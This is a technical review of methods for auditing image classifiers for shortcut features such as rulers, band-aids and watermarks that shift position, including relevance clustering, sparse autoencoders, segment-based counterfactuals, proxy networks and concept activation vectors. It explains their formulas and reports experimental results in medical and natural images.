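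In the 8 by 8 example with 40 ruler images and 160 clean ones, the ruler channel has a similarity of only 0.20 to the lesion channel, because the network uses the ruler in a fifth of the images and the lesion in all of them. A second ruler channel that always received half as much relevance as the first would have a similarity of 1 to it, so the two would form a small cluster away from the lesion channels. The approach works best if the network has several channels for each feature, as large networks often do.

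A common artefact is again harder to find. In the example, the similarity between the ruler and lesion channels would be 0.77 if 90% of the images contained a ruler, and 1 if all of them did.

Data-agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA) needs no images from the dataset. According to Pahde and colleagues, it generates an artificial picture that activates one channel as strongly as possible, then records how strongly all the other channels respond to it. Channels that respond to each other's pictures count as similar. The method can therefore compare ruler detectors without photographs of rulers, regardless of where rulers appear in the real images. But this comparison doesn't show which features the network uses for its decisions.

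For the ResNet50 trained on skin images, DORA singled out channels for rulers and white hair. Comparing the relevances singled out channels for rulers and a bluish tint in the melanoma images, and channels for reflections, band-aids and white hair or lines in other categories. The network used the same ruler channels for melanomas and benign keratoses.

Two artificial artefacts did not stand out in this way. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into 10% of the digestive tract pictures that showed disease. A ResNet50 came to rely on it so heavily that adding the timestamp to every test picture lowered its accuracy from 97% to 60%. The affected pictures formed a clear outlier cluster. The timestamp channels lay close together but not apart from the other channels, so an analyst who inspected groups as well as outliers could still have found them.

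The other was a diffuse shortcut, extra brightness that the researchers added to some chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. SpRAy on latent relevance clearly separated the brightened images, and PCX found a prototype for them. But no channel stood out, and the brightness was not obvious even in the example images for the most relevant channels. A person can recognise a ruler that recurs in different places in a channel's typical images, but will probably overlook a small difference in brightness.

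### Reviewing channels by hand on ImageNet

People can also review the channels without looking for outliers first, as Singla and Feizi did on ImageNet. Their reviewers used heatmaps and visualisations of what activates each channel. They labelled a channel as core if it responded to the object and spurious if it responded to something else, as described in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). This worked for artefacts in any position because the reviewers looked at each picture separately. But the two labels do not record what the spurious feature is.

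Neuhaus and colleagues reviewed directions, which are combinations of channels, instead of single channels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most across the images, then the one at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. According to Pahde and colleagues, the Neuhaus team ranked the first 128 components by how confidently the network classified images in each direction. People then decided which components were spurious. The ranking reduces the work, but a component can still mix a ruler with something else, because the analysis selects for variation and not for objects that people can name.

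Both reviews depend on the example images being typical. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by outlining 18 attributes, such as horns and wheels, in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures. For each attribute and category, they selected the channel whose heatmap best matched the outlines in the pictures that activated it most, then checked whether the heatmap also matched in other pictures of the category. It did for some combinations, such as dogs and floppy ears. Where it doesn't, a reviewer may give the channel a label that fits only its strongest examples. For example, a channel whose top images all show rulers might respond to something else in the rest.

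### Position is not the only obstacle

Clustering can be hard even when the shortcut stays in one place, like the watermark on the smiling faces. Delzer and Bender tested five image collections, four of them in two versions with different links between the shortcut and the label. The shortcuts were the watermark's boldness, background brightness, gender in a test of hair colour, the tint from a hospital's laboratory, and the size of ovarian follicles in a test of their maturity. None was an artefact that could move around the image.

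The researchers used latent relevance and tuned the method at length, but they got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. For follicle size, between 63% and 97% of the labels were correct, depending on the subgroup. They got no usable labels for gender, perhaps because a network can recognise it from many features, including beards, make-up and the shape of the chin.

Sometimes the clusters reflected something else. In one version of the tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image, not by the tint. The bar appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, so it could have been a shortcut too. SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they couldn't tell whether the network relied on either. An auditor searching for unknown shortcuts might want to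 find such clusters, but in this test they counted as failures.

The best layer also varied. Relevance from a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds more clearly than from a late one, while most of the other shortcuts required one of the last layers. Pahde and colleagues also used different layers for different collections. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore has to search several layers.

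### What pooling loses

Pooling also discards position, which can matter. In the COVID-19 audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the network reacted to shoulders in the upper corners of the X-ray. Pooled relevance could show that the network used a shoulder channel, but not that the shoulders mattered only in the corners. Pooling could completely hide the location shortcut in the stars and moons task, since the same channels might respond to a star wherever it is.

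Pooling can also hide how many copies of an artefact an image contains. The maximum is the same for one band-aid as for three equally relevant ones. The sum distinguishes these cases, but not three weakly relevant band-aids from one strongly relevant one. Positive and negative relevance can also cancel in a sum, so a channel with +0.3 in one place and −0.3 in another sums to zero even though it influenced the decision in both places.

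Taking the maximum usually discards negative relevance. If a band-aid counts against melanoma and its channel has no relevance elsewhere, the channel's maximum for the melanoma score is zero, just as if the band-aid had no effect. The analyst therefore also has to run the analysis for the benign categories. In Pahde and colleagues' experiment, the band-aid cluster appeared among the ordinary moles.

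A bigger problem is that one channel can respond to several features. Suppose the network in the 8 by 8 example has a single channel that responds to both tick marks and the edges of lesions. The relevance in this channel sums to 1 for every image, so after pooling, the ruler images look the same as the clean ones. The unpooled map would still show that some of the relevance lies outside the lesion.

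Le and colleagues measured how common such mixing is in the last layer of the ResNet18 trained on skin images. For each channel *i*, they computed a heatmap of what drives it in image *j* and kept only the strongest area $b_{ij}$. They then calculated how much of this area lies on the coloured patch, whose outline is $m_j$, and averaged the result over *N* = 50 images:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum b_{ij} \odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

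The inner sums run over the pixels, and ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The score compares the heatmap and the patch within the same image, so it works wherever the patch lies. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Channels scoring above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and those below 0.2 consistently responded to the lesion. Channels in between switched between the two depending on the image.

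The researchers then disconnected the channels with scores above 0.7. The share of malignant lesions that the network recognised despite an inserted patch rose only from 37% to 40%. When they also retrained the last layer on balanced data, the share was 56%, compared with 51% after retraining with all channels connected. The network with the channels disconnected and the last layer retrained still did better without patches, recognising 77% of malignant lesions. Much of the network's reliance on the patch therefore seems to involve channels that also respond to other features. Channels devoted to the shortcut were harder to find in vision transformers.

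### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

Channels may mix features because the network needs to represent more features than it has channels. It can do so by giving each feature its own combination of channels. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It is a small second network that translates the activations $a$ at one position into a longer list $z$, in which most entries should be zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

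$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in $z$, so the autoencoder learns to describe each position with a few features, which nobody has to name in advance.

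*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied this to a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. The network's last layer has 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, so each image gives 49 lists of 768 numbers, one for each position. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on these lists, treating each one separately. The autoencoder is the same for all 49 positions, so it can detect the same feature anywhere in the image.

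To interpret a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. Some features corresponded to recognisable parts, such as cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were still mixed, such as one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but also to the area around its engines. A feature's position is also only approximate on a 7 by 7 grid.

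Sharma did not look for shortcuts, but an auditor could in principle use the same procedure to find them. If 50 patches from different parts of different skin images all show tick marks, the auditor will probably recognise a ruler. The auditor would then have to test whether the network relies on that feature, for example by setting it to zero and seeing whether the output changes.

In vision transformers, however, the patch where a feature is most active may not show what the feature stands for. Each layer mixes information from all parts of the image, so evidence in one place can activate a feature in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained autoencoders on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used vision transformer. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a piece of bare floor, but the evidence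 for it was spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image.

They found this evidence with a version of LRP for transformers. They started from the feature's activation, rather than the network's output, and traced it back to the image patches that caused it. To test the result, they began with a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The patches that LRP ranked highest restored the feature's activation much faster than the patches where the feature had been most active.

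Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features whose activity and evidence were in different places were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% at layer 22. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

When a ruler changes position, an auditor might therefore look at a patch of bare skin and miss the tick marks that activated the feature from across the image. Pooling would still work, because the feature's maximum is the same wherever it is active. But to find out that the feature represents a ruler, the auditor would have to trace its activation back to the pixels in each image.

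## Can image patches be grouped by what they look like?

Comparing channels discards an artefact's position, but an auditor still has to work out what each channel responds to. The auditor can instead cut the images into patches and group the patches by content. A ruler at the left of one image then falls into the same group as a ruler at the right of another, and the auditor can recognise the rulers by looking at the patches.

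Pixel heatmaps don't allow image patches to be grouped by what they look like. Hinns and Martens (2024) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. They placed each digit in one of four corners and ran SpRAy. In a plot of the result, the images grouped by corner, not by the shape of the digit. This test isolates movement better than the scattered ruler images of Pahde and colleagues, since a digit looks the same in every corner. However, the digit itself moved, not an artefact beside it.

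### Cutting out the pieces

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) developed the forerunner of these methods, automatic concept-based explanation (ACE), for ImageNet classifiers in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They took 50 images of one category and divided each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments that follow the edges in the picture. They resized every segment to the network's input size, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded the network's activations in a late layer. This step discards the segment's position, because the network receives a ruler, for example, on its own wherever it lay in the original image.

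K-means then sorts the segments into 25 groups by their activations. The researchers kept the 40 most typical segments of each group and scored the groups with TCAV, the concept score from Adebayo and colleagues' user study. A group's TCAV score is the share of the category's images whose category score rises when their activations move towards the group's. ACE takes TCAV's example images from the groups, so nobody has to suspect the feature beforehand.

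For pictures of basketball, the most important group of segments showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also pasted segments from a category's four most important groups onto a blank image at random places. For 20 of the 100 categories they studied, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages. Networks can therefore rely on parts of an image almost regardless of where those parts are.

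People found the groups easy to interpret. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six segments, they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for groups made by hand.

ACE is less suitable for rare artefacts because it is designed to remove rare groups. With 50 images, ACE keeps a group if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter and there are more than 50 of them, or if there are more than 100 of them. If rulers were as common as in ISIC 2019, about 7 of the 50 images would contain one, and ACE would keep the ruler group only if those seven rulers produced more than 100 segments. An auditor could relax these limits, but would then have to look through more meaningless groups. ACE is still used, and *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute ACE's scores.

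### Counting the changes that flip the answer

Hinns and Martens group the pieces by name instead of by activations, and they test each piece directly. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides every image into regions and names each one, for example "rock" or "person".
2. A program alters one region at a time by blurring it, changing its colour or filling it in with an image generator.
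3. The classifier receives the altered image. If its answer changes, the region has caused a flip.
4. The analyst adds up the flips for each name over the whole dataset.

For a name $l$, the counterfactual frequency is

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathrm{label}(S_x^j)=l \;\text{ and }\; g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\right]$$

Here $S_x^j$ is region *j* of image $i_x$, $c_x$ is the classifier's original answer and $g$ is its answer after the change. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use coordinates, so flips from rulers in different places are added together.

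In one test, the researchers applied this to a network that recognised actions such as climbing and diving. It was right on 99.4% of the training images but only 21.4% of the test images, which had different surroundings. In the training pictures of climbing, rock regions caused 46.2% of all flips, followed by trees with 11.7%. This revealed the network's reliance on rock without any test images. The 46.2% probably overstates that reliance, because rock fills much of these pictures and blurring a large area is more likely to change the answer.

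In another test, the researchers replaced the water in pictures of rowing boats with generated grass. This changed a standard ResNet50's prediction for 68.8% of the regions labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". The generator sometimes also altered the rowers' faces or added text, so the missing water may not explain every change.

The test closest to a moving artefact used pictures of horses and zebras. Hinns and Martens added a watermark to 10% of the horse pictures, trained a network to tell the two animals apart, and counted the flips in two ways:

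| Region | Flips as a share of all images | Flips as a share of the region's occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

Trees rank first in the first column because they appear in so many pictures. The watermark ranks first in the second column, but by so little that an auditor who did not know about it would have had as much reason to suspect banners. The researchers also do not report a comparison with a network trained without watermarks, which would show how many flips come from the editing alone.

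Hinns and Martens also spread watermarks evenly over the four corners. Of the resulting flips, 29.6% came from the bottom left, 25.9% from the top left and 22.2% from each corner on the right. They see a slight preference for the left. But these percentages match 8, 7, 6 and 6 flips out of 27, and if the counts were that small, the difference could easily be chance. The table by name combines all four corners into one entry, which a pixel-by-pixel average cannot do.

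### Missing names and broken rulers

The general segmentation model in these tests has 133 labels, none of which is "watermark". Hinns and Martens therefore used a second model, which marks regions that match a text prompt, and entered "watermark". This only works for artefacts that someone has thought of, and the second model also marked wrong regions more often than the first. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) introduces 2,146 edited examples for testing whether text-prompted models reject a misleading name.

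Areas without a name still appear in the results. In the climbing test, the researchers labelled them "unrecognised", and these areas caused 5.4% of the flips. A high count for this label would be a warning, but the auditor would have to look at the areas to find out what they contain.

Segmentation can also cut an artefact into pieces. Suppose that, as in the 8 by 8 example, the ruler contributes 0.6 to the melanoma score and the lesion 0.4, and the network classifies the image as melanoma if the total is above 0.5. Removing the whole ruler leaves 0.4 and changes the classification. If the segmentation splits the ruler into three equal parts, removing one of them leaves 0.8, so the classification stays the same. Because Hinns and Martens change only one region at a time, the ruler would never enter their table, even if many images contained it.

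An intact ruler can be missed too. If the ruler contributes 0.3 to the score and the lesion 0.7, removing the ruler doesn't change the answer, even though the network partly relies on it. Recording how far the score falls, instead of whether the answer flips, would help in both cases.

### Searching with a simpler network

In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) look for suspicious patches without naming them. Their method suits auditors who can see a network's answers but not its inner workings, for example because another company built it. The auditors need the training data, which they use to train a proxy, a second network that is easier to interpret.

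The proxy is a BagNet, a convolutional network that scores each small patch separately and averages the scores:

$$s = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w^\top h(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is one of $P$ overlapping patches, $h$ computes its features and $w$ weights them. Since $h$ and $w$ are the same for every patch, a patch has the same score wherever it lies. The experiment used images of 100 by 160 pixels, each with 198 patches of 17 by 17 pixels.

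The task was to decide whether a street scene contained a car. The researchers looked for patches that scored in the top 1% for "car" but showed no part of a car, according to a detailed labelling of the scenes. Some showed rubbish bins, kerbs or parts of buildings. The researchers then copied each patch to all 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and gave the altered images to the original network, a ResNet50.

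The ResNet50 mistook 10% of these car-free images for images with cars before the patches were copied, and 20% afterwards. On average, a suspicious patch changed the answer at 20.6 of the 198 positions, or about 10%, compared with 11.9 positions for an ordinary car-free patch. Shuffling the suspicious patches' pixels, or replacing them with their average colour, reduced the 20.6 to between 5 and 8. Most of the effect therefore came from what the patches showed rather than from their pasted edges.

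The method works, but its 10% success rate is modest. The proxy was far more susceptible, with an average of 67.4 positions. The two networks share only their training data and task, so they may learn different shortcuts. Testing the patches on the original network removes false positives, but it can't find a shortcut that the proxy never learned, such as one visible only in an area larger than 17 by 17 pixels.

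The networks also differed in how a patch's position affected their response. The ResNet50 reacted mainly to patches in the lower part of the image, where cars usually are, and hardly at all to patches above street level. The BagNet cannot learn this dependence on position. If Rosenzweig and colleagues had tried each patch in only one place, they could have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

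### Grouping regions and ranking the groups

Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that clustering the important patches would let a person spot the common shortcuts, but they did not try it. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) clusters image regions to audit vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. It cuts the images into regions, uses the audited model to convert each region into a list of numbers, and clusters the lists.

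They then check whether a group could explain the model's errors. For the misclassified images that contain a region from the group, they find the region that best matches the wrong answer. If it belongs to the group in fewer than a quarter of these images, they discard the group. They rank the remaining groups by how much the accuracy differs between images with and without such a region. For a category *y*, the difference is

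$$G^y = w_y\,(p_{in}^y - p_{out}^y), \qquad w_y = \frac{2\min(n_{in}^y,\, n_{out}^y)}{n_{in}^y + n_{out}^y}$$

where $p_{in}^y$ and $p_{out}^y$ are the accuracies with and without the region and $n_{in}^y$ and $n_{out}^y$ are the numbers of images. The final score adds up the sizes of these differences over all categories.

The weight $w_y$ prevents a few chance errors from dominating the ranking, but it also lowers the rank of rare artefacts. If 2.45% of the images contained ink, the weight would be 0.049, and an accuracy difference of 50 points would count as 2.5. A feature present in half of the images would outrank the ink with a difference of 3 points.

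Varma and colleagues tested this on 654 models that had learned a known shortcut. In the top-ranked group, 61.8% of the ten most typical regions showed the shortcut, compared with 21.2% when the regions were in random order. For the models with the strongest shortcuts, the figure was 91.1%. Many of the shortcuts were everyday objects that can appear anywhere in an ordinary photograph. But for these photographs, the researchers supplied the correct boxes around the objects, so the test skipped the segmentation step, which might cut through an artefact.

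They also examined models published by others. PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, recognised an enlarged heart 15.3 percentage points more often in X-rays that showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. CLIP, a general model, recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 points more often in pictures with shop signs, though a sign is arguably a fair clue to a restaurant.

### Putting the groups into words

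A language model can describe a group of patches so that the auditor doesn't have to interpret hundreds of image fragments. In the best-supported example, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues audited a vision transformer that divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, 2025).

They first averaged the last-layer activations over all the squares of each image and sorted the images into two clusters. From each cluster they took the 20 most typical images and scored every square *p* in them by its average distance from the squares of the other cluster:

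$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{other}|}\sum_{q \in C_{other}} \lVert K(p) - K(q)\rVert_2$$

$K(p)$ is the square's key, a list of numbers that the transformer uses to compare squares. The researchers kept the 200 highest-scoring squares. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a short caption for each, and a language model summarised the captions as one suspected shortcut.

The artefacts changed position in at least two of the three datasets. In the skin images, half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, compared with 10 of 2,000 malignant ones. The researchers pasted a slightly rotated "L" or "R" marker into any of the four corners of the knee X-rays, in 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The third dataset contained cartons with Chinese watermarks. The summaries mentioned blue and yellow circles, letters with numbers, and Chinese writing. Kuhn and colleagues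 checked 200 of the squares from the skin images, and all showed a coloured patch.

In a user study, 50 people read the summaries without seeing any images and chose the one that most likely described a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because there was often more than one correct answer. The researchers had made sure that the right artefact was among the answers, so the study shows that people can recognise a shortcut from such a description, but it doesn't show that the procedure always produces a description of the shortcut.

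Kuhn and colleagues also tested reliance by deleting squares that resembled the suspicious ones. The last two columns give the accuracy on images in which the artefact contradicted the label, such as malignant lesions with a coloured patch:

| Dataset | Deleted something in images with the artefact | Deleted something in images without it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
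| Skin | 89.6% | 5.0% | 51.7% | 61.0% |
| Knee | 100% | 0% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| Cartons | 86.0% | 8.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% |

These figures are strong evidence that content can identify an artefact even when its position changes. But the artefacts were conspicuous, and common enough for two clusters to separate them. Ink that appeared in only one image out of 40 would be unlikely to form one of two clusters. On photographs of faces, where the expected shortcut was gender, the squares showed clothing, jewellery and neckties instead.

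More recent methods produce similar names in other ways. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that produced names such as "green circular patch" for skin images without any information about artefacts. Filtering by these names found 83.4% of the images with a coloured patch, and 95.5% of the selected images contained one. However, the researchers used patch labels to choose which groups of names to filter by. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method that uses whole images instead of cutting them into patches. One model captions the images and another lists everything the captions mention. The method then tests which of these things a vision-language model associates with a given answer. Its vocabulary is open and it doesn't use position, but a caption may leave out a small ruler at the edge of an image.

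Some of these systems look for artefacts that are already known. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a vision-language model judges whether the highlighted areas of a skin image cover the lesion or a bandage, and its instructions already state that bandages are spurious.

A wrong name can be worse than no name. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that the labels "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" responded most strongly to ink markings on the skin. Purpura and petechiae are spots caused by bleeding under the skin, so an auditor who read only that second label would mistake the shortcut for a medical sign. The models that supply the names also have shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) traces much of this bias in one of them, Qwen2-VL, to the part that processes the image. An auditor should therefore always look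 at the image pieces that a name describes.

### When there is nothing to cut out

All these methods except captioning can detect an artefact only if it occupies its own region. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only features that consist of groups of pixels. A diffuse shortcut is present in every piece, so no group stands out. A trace too faint for the segmentation to outline ends up in the same piece as the skin around it.

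Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, use whole images instead of cutting them into patches. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses each image into a few numbers, here 10 or 32, and another reconstructs the image from them. They used Beta-VAE, a version trained to make each number describe an independent property, or latent factor, such as colour or size.

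To find factors that differ between the categories, the researchers measured how far each factor's values in one category would have to shift to match those in another (the Wasserstein distance). They also measured how much weight a simple classifier gave to each factor. A person then watched how the reconstructed image changed as one factor increased, and decided whether that factor was a shortcut. In all six datasets they tested, a spurious feature was among the top three factors by both measures. In photographs of lemons, the spurious feature was that bad lemons tended to be closer to the camera, which nobody had reported before.

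This method finds suspicious correlations in the data but does not show that a particular classifier relies on them. It also has not been tested on a small artefact that changes position. The shortcuts in the image datasets were colour, background, gender, zoom and the patient's position. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the position was itself the shortcut, and the factor that encoded it also changed how the lungs looked.

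Ideally, one factor would encode whether a ruler is present and others would encode where it lies. Of these, only the presence factor would then differ between benign and malignant images. But this separation isn't guaranteed. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues cite a proof that no method can learn independent factors without assumptions about the data, and they note that shortcuts make separating the factors harder because shortcuts are correlated with the label.

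Suppose a single factor is −1 for a ruler at the left, +1 for a ruler at the right and 0 for no ruler. Suppose also that every malignant image has a ruler, half on each side, and no benign image has one. The factor then averages 0 in both categories, so the simple classifier can't use it. The Wasserstein distance between the categories is 1, so it would still reveal the difference. A person who increased the factor would see a ruler disappear from the left and reappear on the right.

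The autoencoder may also leave the ruler out. An artefact of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 2.4% of the 128 by 128 images the researchers used, so omitting it barely lowers the overall quality of the reconstruction. The autoencoder has only 10 or 32 numbers to describe each image, and using them for the lesion and the skin improves the reconstruction more.

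## How can a few known examples lead to the rest?

Clustering or chance may give an auditor a few images with the same artefact. The auditor then needs to find the others, either to measure how the network treats them or to correct the network. Opening images at random is slow when the artefact is rare. In ISIC 2019, the auditor would look at about 41 images for every one with ink.

A concept activation vector (CAV) can shorten the search. It is a direction in a network's internal activations that separates images with a given feature from images without it. Anders and colleagues used SpRAy's clustering to find the first examples of an artefact, then fitted a CAV to those examples to represent the artefact inside the network.

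### One weight for each channel

To fit a CAV, the analyst runs images with and without the artefact through the network and records the activations in one layer. Pahde and colleagues then keep only the maximum activation in each channel, a form of spatial pooling. Each image becomes a list of *m* numbers, one per channel, and the CAV is a list of *m* weights.

The tick-mark channel is again 0.9 where the ruler lies and 0.1 elsewhere. Suppose the ruler can lie in 60 places and the analyst has ten ruler images, each with the ruler in a different place. Without pooling, the CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position. Only the ten places in the examples get a weight for the ruler, so the ruler in a new image has a five in six chance of lying where the weight is zero. With pooling, the channel has one value per image, 0.9 with a ruler and 0.1 without, and its single weight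 applies wherever the ruler lies.

Pooling also leaves the analyst far fewer weights to estimate, which should help when examples are few. But it isn't always the best choice. Delzer and Bender treated pooling as a setting to tune and tried the maximum, the mean and no pooling.

They also advise taking both sets of images from the same category. Coloured patches, for example, occur only beside benign lesions, so if the images without patches included malignant lesions, the CAV would partly describe the difference between benign and malignant.

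### Classifier weights or a difference of means

The usual way to find the direction is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and take its weights. With a support vector machine (SVM), the most common choice, the weights $h$ and an offset $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; 1-t_i\,(h^\top a_i+b)\right)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_2$$

Here $a_i$ is the pooled list for image *i*, and $t_i$ is +1 if the image contains the artefact and −1 if not. The first part penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second penalises large weights.

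Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-based CAV as an alternative. It measures how each channel changes with the label:

$$h^{pat}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[a,t]}{\sigma_t^2}=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

With labels of 1 and 0, this is the average list for images with the artefact, $\mu^{+}$, minus the average list for images without it, $\mu^{-}$.

A classifier's weights can differ considerably from the difference of means. Suppose channel A responds to both rulers and hair, while channel B responds only to hair. An image with hair amount *s* has activations (*s*, *s*) without a ruler and (1 + *s*, *s*) with one, and *s* varies between 0 and 2 in both sets. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change in activations from adding a ruler. The classifier learns weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting B from A cancels the hair. It therefore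 weights B as heavily as A, although B responds only to hair, which has nothing to do with whether a ruler is present.

The classifier's weights are better than the pattern for finding rulers. Suppose a ruler image without hair has the values (1, 0) and a very hairy clean image has (2, 2). The classifier scores them 1 and 0, while the pattern scores them 1 and 2 and so wrongly ranks the hairy image above the ruler image. The pattern is better for describing what a ruler does inside the network.

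*Navigating Neural Space* confirms both points experimentally. It compares the CAVs with a true direction, found by running the same image through the network with and without an inserted artefact. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction, and the SVM separated the images better. The artefacts included a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and extra brightness in hand X-rays.

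### Ranking, checking and refitting

The score for a new image is the projection of its pooled activations onto the CAV, which Pahde and colleagues call the bias score:

$$s_{bias}(x)=h^\top a(x)$$

A high score means that the image probably contains the artefact. The auditor uses it in a loop:

1. Fit a CAV to the images currently labelled as having the artefact and those labelled as clean.
2. Compute the bias score of every image labelled as clean.
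3. Look at a fixed number of the highest-scoring images and correct their labels.
4. Refit the CAV with the new labels and repeat until they stop changing.

The loop can reach stable labels and stop before the auditor has found every ruler. If all the first examples show white rulers, transparent ones may score low, and the auditor never looks at low-scoring images. A varied set of first examples therefore matters more than a large set of near-duplicates.

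To test the ranking, Pahde and colleagues fitted SVM-based CAVs and scored test images not used in the fitting. They also ranked the images by the best single channel, chosen on separate validation images. Each cell of the table gives the average precision for the CAV and then for the single channel. Average precision is based on the share of images with the artefact among those ranked so far, measured at each image that contains it. The average of these shares is 1 if all the images with the artefact come first.

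| Network and layer | Band-aid | Ruler | Pacemaker | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.99 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.29 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.52 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.43 / 0.83 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
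| ResNet50, block 2 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| ResNet50, block 3 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.83 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.47 / 0.15 | 0.90 / 0.79 |

The results for band-aids and rulers are the most relevant because both change position freely. The CAVs ranked them almost perfectly. The CAV did better than the single channel in 33 of 36 comparisons, which makes sense if networks spread an artefact over several channels and use the same channels for other things. But the best result for pacemakers came from one channel in the last block of the ResNet50, so single channels are worth checking too.

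The choice of layer makes little difference for band-aids but a large one for pacemakers. In the VGG16, the average precision for pacemakers rises from 0.16 in layer 4 to 0.87 in layer 10, presumably because only later layers detect the whole device. An auditor can compare layers on the examples already labelled, but the comparison will be rough with only a handful of them.

AUROC makes the rankings look better than they are in practice. In layer 13 of the VGG16, the best single channel for band-aids has an AUROC of 0.97 but an average precision of only 0.32. If 25 of 1,000 images contain a band-aid, an AUROC of 0.97 means about 29 clean images rank above a typical band-aid image, so the auditor would see more clean images than band-aids.

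Some of the apparent errors were errors in the labels. Pahde and colleagues looked at some of the highest-scoring images among those labelled as having no ruler or no pacemaker, and found the artefact in them. They also found a barely visible ink mark that the annotators had missed. However, the CAVs in this test used the existing labels for the training images, so the scores don't show how well the loop works when it starts with ten examples. *Navigating Neural Space* warns that SVM-based CAVs change with the random seed when data are scarce.

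### Finding the place again

The pooled score tells the auditor which images contain a ruler but not where it is. The position is still available in the activations before pooling. Pahde and colleagues multiply these by the CAV:

$$R_{cyx}(x)=h_c\, a_{cyx}(x)$$

In the earlier example, the pattern-based CAV gives the tick-mark channel a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Multiplying this weight by the channel's activation gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at the ruler and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 everywhere else. The analyst treats these products as relevance and uses LRP to pass them back through the earlier layers to the pixels, which produces a heatmap for "ruler" instead of "melanoma".

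Otsu's method then turns the heatmap into a mask. It uses the threshold that best divides the pixel values into a high and a low group. Because it finds a threshold for any heatmap, it would outline a region even in a clean image. The auditor should therefore apply it only to images that the ranking and visual check have confirmed.

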